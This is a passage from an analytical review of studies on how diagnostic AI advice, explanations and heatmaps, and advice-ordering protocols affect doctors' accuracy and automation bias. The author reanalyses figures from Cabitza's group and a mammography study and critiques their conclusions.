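Despite the 38 harmful changes, the AI made the experts' estimates more accurate on average. Without a time limit, their typical error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points. Many estimates moved closer to the truth without crossing the threshold, and a count of right and wrong answers doesn't include those improvements. In their final estimates, the experts gave almost as much weight to the AI's figure as to their own earlier one. People may look much less stubborn when they can move part of the way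 towards advice than when they must choose between "torn" and "intact".

More experienced experts moved less towards the AI, as Arnold and Sutton would predict. Time pressure made the experts rely on it slightly more, but automation bias occurred in 19 cases both with and without the time limit. The errors in those cases were larger under pressure, averaging 27.8 percentage points compared with 19.4. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure makes automation bias more severe, but with so few cases and such varied errors, the difference could easily be due to chance.

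## Changing how the AI gives its advice: explanations, order and added effort

A hospital that buys a diagnostic system may be unable to make it more accurate, but it can choose how doctors receive the advice. The system can explain its diagnoses or just state them. It can show them before or after the doctor commits to an answer, or it can withhold the diagnosis and offer material that takes more work to use. Cabitza's group has studied all these options.

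### Explanations and the white-box paradox

People call an AI system a black box when they cannot see how it reaches its answers. Explainable AI (XAI) gives reasons along with its advice. The knee MRI study explained the AI's advice with heatmaps, coloured overlays marking the parts of the scan that counted most towards the diagnosis. The ECG study used short texts describing the trace.

Explanations are meant to help doctors tell good advice from bad, but a plausible explanation may also make wrong advice more convincing. Cabitza and colleagues cite an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether or not it was right. They use the term "white-box paradox" for cases where an explanation leaves decisions no better or makes them worse.

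In 2023, *Rams, Hounds and White Boxes* reported the paradox in the group's own data. The less specialised radiologists in the MRI study reached 84% accuracy with plain advice but only 73% with explained advice, below the 77% they reached without help. The subspecialists reached 85% with plain advice and 80% with explained advice. Wrong advice also overturned more correct answers when it came with a heatmap.

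However, most of that gap seems to have existed before the radiologists saw any advice. They received plain advice on one set of 60 scans and advice with explanations on a different set. Campagner and colleagues later published the decision impact for each condition. Dividing the final odds of a right answer by the decision impact gives the odds before the advice, which convert to the following percentages.

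| Radiologists | Advice | Accuracy before advice (calculated) | Accuracy after advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less specialised | Plain | 82% | 84% |
| Less specialised | Explained | 72% | 73% |
| Subspecialists | Plain | 85% | 85% |
| Subspecialists | Explained | 79% | 80% |

The calculated figures average 77% for the first group and 82% for the second, close to the published unaided accuracies of 77% and 81%. The scans with explanations were apparently harder. Explained advice raised accuracy by about one percentage point in both groups, so the explanations helped little, but I see no sign here that they lowered accuracy.

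The automation bias scores are only slightly more worrying. The less specialised radiologists scored 0.22 with explanations (interval 0.10 to 0.49) and 0.10 without them (0.03 to 0.31), so they gave up about 18% and 9% of their right answers when wrong advice contradicted them. Overlapping intervals do not rule out a real difference, but a gap at least this large would occur about one time in four if explanations had no effect, even if the decisions were independent. Harder scans could also produce such a gap, because a radiologist who is unsure of a right answer may give it up more easily.

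The 2023 paper and the 2026 reanalysis seem to measure different things, which would explain why their ECG results look contradictory. The 2023 paper reported that explanations increased automation bias, but in the reanalysis the novices' score was 0.62 with plain advice and 0.11 with explanations. The ECG readers could revise their answers twice, once after the diagnosis and again after the explanation. Novices' accuracy rose from 45% to 63% after the diagnosis and to 67% after the explanation. Those two steps correspond to decision impacts of about 2.1 and 1.2, and Campagner and colleagues report 2.07 for plain advice and 1.18 for explained advice. Their score for explained advice therefore appears to cover only the changes that novices made after reading the explanation, when the diagnosis had already had its effect.

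Combining the two steps removes the contradiction. When the AI wrongly contradicted novices' right answers, they abandoned about 38% of those answers after seeing the diagnosis and about 10% of the rest after reading the explanation, for a total of about 44%. The share of the AI's corrections that they accepted rose from about two-thirds after the diagnosis to about three-quarters after the explanation. So after reading the explanations, novices followed the AI more often both when it was right and when it was wrong, and on balance they gained four points of accuracy.

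This also undermines the 2026 paper's claim that explanations worsened self-anchoring bias in the ECG study. The novices' score rose from 0.51 to 2.27, but the second figure covers only wrong answers that novices had already refused to change once, and people who have refused once are likely to be hard to persuade.

The study's explanations were also unusual. A cardiologist wrote them, although participants believed they came from the AI, and deliberately made 40% of them incorrect or not fully relevant. The results may reflect the effects of flawed explanations more than good ones. The study had no group that reconsidered its answer a third time without seeing an explanation, so some of the late changes may have had nothing to do with the explanations.

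In a larger version of the group's X-ray study, with 16 orthopaedists and 18 images, accuracy rose by about nine points, as it had in the smaller one. Every diagnosis came with a heatmap, so the study shows that explained advice can work well, but not whether the heatmaps contributed to the gain. Casolin and colleagues used Cabitza's measures to test different styles of explanation on 274 participants and found no benefit from explanations.

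### A study in which heatmaps helped

The best evidence in favour of explanations comes from outside the group. Filippo Pesapane, a radiologist at the European Institute of Oncology in Milan, led a study of mammography that appeared in the journal *European Radiology* in 2026. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes how six breast radiologists read the same 200 examinations three times, at least a month apart, first without help, then with AI, and finally with AI and heatmaps. In 30% of the examinations, the researchers secretly shifted the AI's assessment by one category on a scale of how suspicious the image looked.

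| When the radiologists saw the altered advice | Misled by plain advice | Misled by advice with heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Before giving an answer | 65 of 180 (36%) | 32 of 180 (18%) |
| After giving an answer | 61 of 180 (34%) | 31 of 180 (17%) |

The second row matches Cabitza's definition of automation bias more closely, because it counts radiologists who had the right answer and gave it up. The 34% is a share of all the altered cases, including any that the radiologists had initially got wrong, so the share of right answers given up would be at least that high. Even 34% is about twice the rate in the group's pooled analysis, perhaps because an error of one category is harder to spot than a wrong diagnosis.

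The least experienced readers benefited most from the heatmaps. When they saw the advice first, the share of altered cases that misled them fell from 41.7% to 20.0%. But there were only two readers at each level of experience.

The fall in errors is too large to attribute to chance, but the heatmaps may not account for all of it. The radiologists saw them in the third round, after seeing every examination twice and working with an AI that was often slightly wrong. Some may have become better at reading the cases or more suspicious of the advice. To control for this, half of the radiologists should have seen the heatmaps in the second round and the plain advice in the third.

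If the benefit is real, it may depend on whether an explanation helps the doctor check the advice. A heatmap that highlights healthy tissue gives the radiologist a reason to doubt a suspicious rating. In Pesapane's study, the researchers altered the ratings, so a heatmap from the original model might not have matched them, and the mismatch could have exposed the error. The ECG texts were more like an argument for the AI's diagnosis. A novice who could not read the trace well enough to reject the diagnosis might not have been able to reject the argument either.

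This would explain why the results vary, but nobody has tested it by giving the same doctors both kinds of explanation on the same cases. For now, a hospital has no good reason to assume that explanations will either protect its doctors from wrong advice or make matters worse.

### Showing the advice first

The main surprise in *Rams, Hounds and White Boxes* was that readers were more accurate in the AI-first protocol, where they saw the advice straight away, than in the human-first protocol. Earlier experiments with members of the public had led the group to expect the opposite.

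| Study | Readers | Human-first, plain advice | Human-first, explained | AI-first, plain advice | AI-first, explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | Less specialised | 84% | 73% | 81% | 83% |
| Knee MRI | Subspecialists | 85% | 80% | 85% | 86% |
| ECG | Novices | 63% | 67% | 83% | 82% |
| ECG | Experts | 68% | 69% | 82% | 82% |

The MRI result is weak. With plain advice, the order made no difference to the subspecialists, and the others did slightly better when they answered first. The AI-first protocol's advantage comes from the human-first scans with explanations, which seem to have been harder from the start.

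The ECG result is much stronger. The researchers randomly assigned 21 readers to the human-first protocol and 23 to the AI-first protocol, and both groups read the same 20 traces. A difference of 13 to 20 points is large. Cabitza and colleagues suggest that doctors who have committed to an answer defend it, whereas doctors who see the advice first treat it as a starting point and think the case through. The first part of this explanation fits Fogliato's finding that radiology readers agreed with the AI less often after recording a provisional answer.

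Still, the AI-first novices' score of 83% is surprisingly high. The AI was right on 14 of the 20 traces, so novices who accepted all of its good advice would have scored 70% from those traces alone. To reach 83%, they also had to be right at least 43% of the time on the six traces where the AI was wrong. Novices working alone were right only 45% of the time across all the traces. The AI-first novices must therefore have taken nearly all of the good advice and suffered almost no harm from the bad, although bad advice made the other novices lose more than a third of their right answers. Perhaps seeing the advice early helps that much, but the AI-first group may also have contained better readers. Nobody recorded their unaided answers, so this can't be checked.

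In Pesapane's study, the order hardly mattered. Plain but wrong advice misled the radiologists in 36% of cases when they saw it first and 34% when they saw it second. But that comparison covers only wrong advice, while the group's explanation is mainly about doctors who resist good advice.

### Keeping the doctor and the AI apart

In *Five Degrees of Separation* (2025), Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues compared the two protocols with three other arrangements: the doctor alone, the AI alone, and one they call displacement, in which the doctor never sees the AI's advice. In displacement, if the doctor and the AI agree, their shared answer stands. If they disagree, a second doctor reads the case without knowing about the disagreement and gives the final answer.

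| Arrangement | Knee MRI | ECG | Spinal X-ray | Endoscopy | Source of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor alone | 76% | 54% | 79% | 77% | Observed |
| AI alone | 80% | 70% | 78% | 82% | Accuracy of the AI's advice |
| AI-first | 84% | 82% | Not tested | Not tested | Observed |
| Human-first | 77% | 66% | 88% | 80% | Observed |
| Second doctor settles disagreements | 87% | 63% | 89% | 85% | Simulated |

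The second-doctor arrangement performed best on three of the four tasks, but the researchers only simulated it. They repeatedly picked a case and a participant at random. If that participant's first answer differed from the AI's, they used another participant's first answer instead.

The arrangement amounts to a majority vote between two doctors and the AI. If *H* is the accuracy of the average doctor, *A* is the accuracy of the AI, and their errors are unrelated, the accuracy of the vote is:

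*H* × *A* + (1 − *H*) × *A* × *H* + *H* × (1 − *A*) × *H*

The first term covers cases where the first doctor and the AI are both right. In the second, the first doctor is wrong and the second doctor agrees with the AI. In the third, the AI is wrong and the second doctor agrees with the first. For the MRI study, with *H* at 0.76 and *A* at 0.80, the total is 0.87, which matches the simulation. For endoscopy, the formula gives about 0.88 but the simulation gave 0.85, probably because doctors and the AI tend to get the same videos wrong.

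Much of the gain comes from asking more people. By the same reasoning, a majority vote among three radiologists with 76% accuracy would be right about 85% of the time without AI. Replacing one of the three with the AI saves labour. Three radiologists would need about 2.4 readings per scan, if the third read only the scans on which the first two disagreed, while two radiologists and the AI would need about 1.3. For the ECGs, the vote did worse than the AI alone, because the second doctor was right only a little more than half the time.

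The paper describes the simulated arrangement as significantly better than all the others for MRI and endoscopy, which overstates the certainty. The researchers calculated its margin of error from the number of simulation runs, so they could make the margin as small as they liked by running more simulations. More runs do not reduce the real uncertainty, which comes from having only 14 radiologists in the MRI study.

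Cabitza and colleagues also offer a chart that predicts the best arrangement from the doctors' accuracy, the AI's accuracy and the appropriate reliance score. They report that its predictions were correct in all four studies. For the AI-first protocol, the predicted accuracy is the higher of the AI's accuracy and the appropriate reliance score. That score for the ECG study is 0.84 in this paper, but 0.52 and 0.17 in the group's other papers. With either of the lower values, the chart would have predicted 70% for the AI-first protocol, no better than the AI alone. The score needs to be more stable before a hospital uses this chart to choose an arrangement.

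### Making the doctor do more of the thinking

The group's other proposal is "frictional AI", which deliberately makes advice harder to accept without thinking, whereas most software designers try to remove effort. The human-first protocol is a simple example, since the doctor has to work out an answer before seeing the AI's.

Other designs change the advice itself. One "judicial" design presents arguments for each possible diagnosis, as opposing lawyers would, and leaves the decision to the doctor. Another shows similar past cases. In *Never Tell Me the Odds* (2024), Cabitza, Natali and colleagues tested this second design on 16 orthopaedists looking for fractures in spinal X-rays. The orthopaedists first gave their own diagnosis. The system then showed them comparable X-rays with and without fractures, without recommending either diagnosis. They compared these with the original image and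 gave a final answer.

The past cases did not noticeably improve the orthopaedists' accuracy. The orthopaedists found them useful, especially the less experienced ones, and became more confident in their diagnoses. The paper treats this rise in confidence as a good sign, but more confidence without more accuracy is not obviously an improvement, because it could make a doctor less likely to ask a colleague about a doubtful case. The AI also gives no verdict in this design, so automation bias as the group defines it cannot occur, and a low rate of it would not show that the doctors had thought harder.

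The argument for friction therefore depends mostly on long-term effects. Fregosi, Natali and Cabitza warn that AI advice can encourage passive acceptance and gradually erode clinicians' skill and sense of responsibility. A 2025 review by Natali, Marconi and colleagues, *AI-induced Deskilling in Medicine*, distinguishes experienced doctors, who may lose skills they have, from trainees, who may never acquire them if they always work with AI. In 1998, Arnold and Sutton predicted something similar for auditors. If these warnings are right, a hospital might sensibly accept slightly lower accuracy now to keep doctors who can manage when the AI is wrong or unavailable.

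The group's four user studies cannot show whether this happens, because none of them retested doctors without AI after months of using it. *Five Degrees of Separation* rates each arrangement's risk to skill, but the ratings are the researchers' own judgements, which they describe as general and intuitive. The ratings are also not entirely consistent. The paper recommends the human-first protocol over the second-doctor arrangement for X-rays because it may carry less risk of deskilling, but elsewhere says the second-doctor arrangement reduces skill erosion. The second claim seems at least as plausible, since doctors in that arrangement read every case without help.

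Although their own results favoured the AI-first protocol, Cabitza and colleagues recommend that hospitals use the human-first protocol when they introduce an AI system and return to it at regular intervals. Hospitals could then use doctors' first answers to check whether their unaided accuracy was falling, and their final answers to check whether the AI was still helping them.
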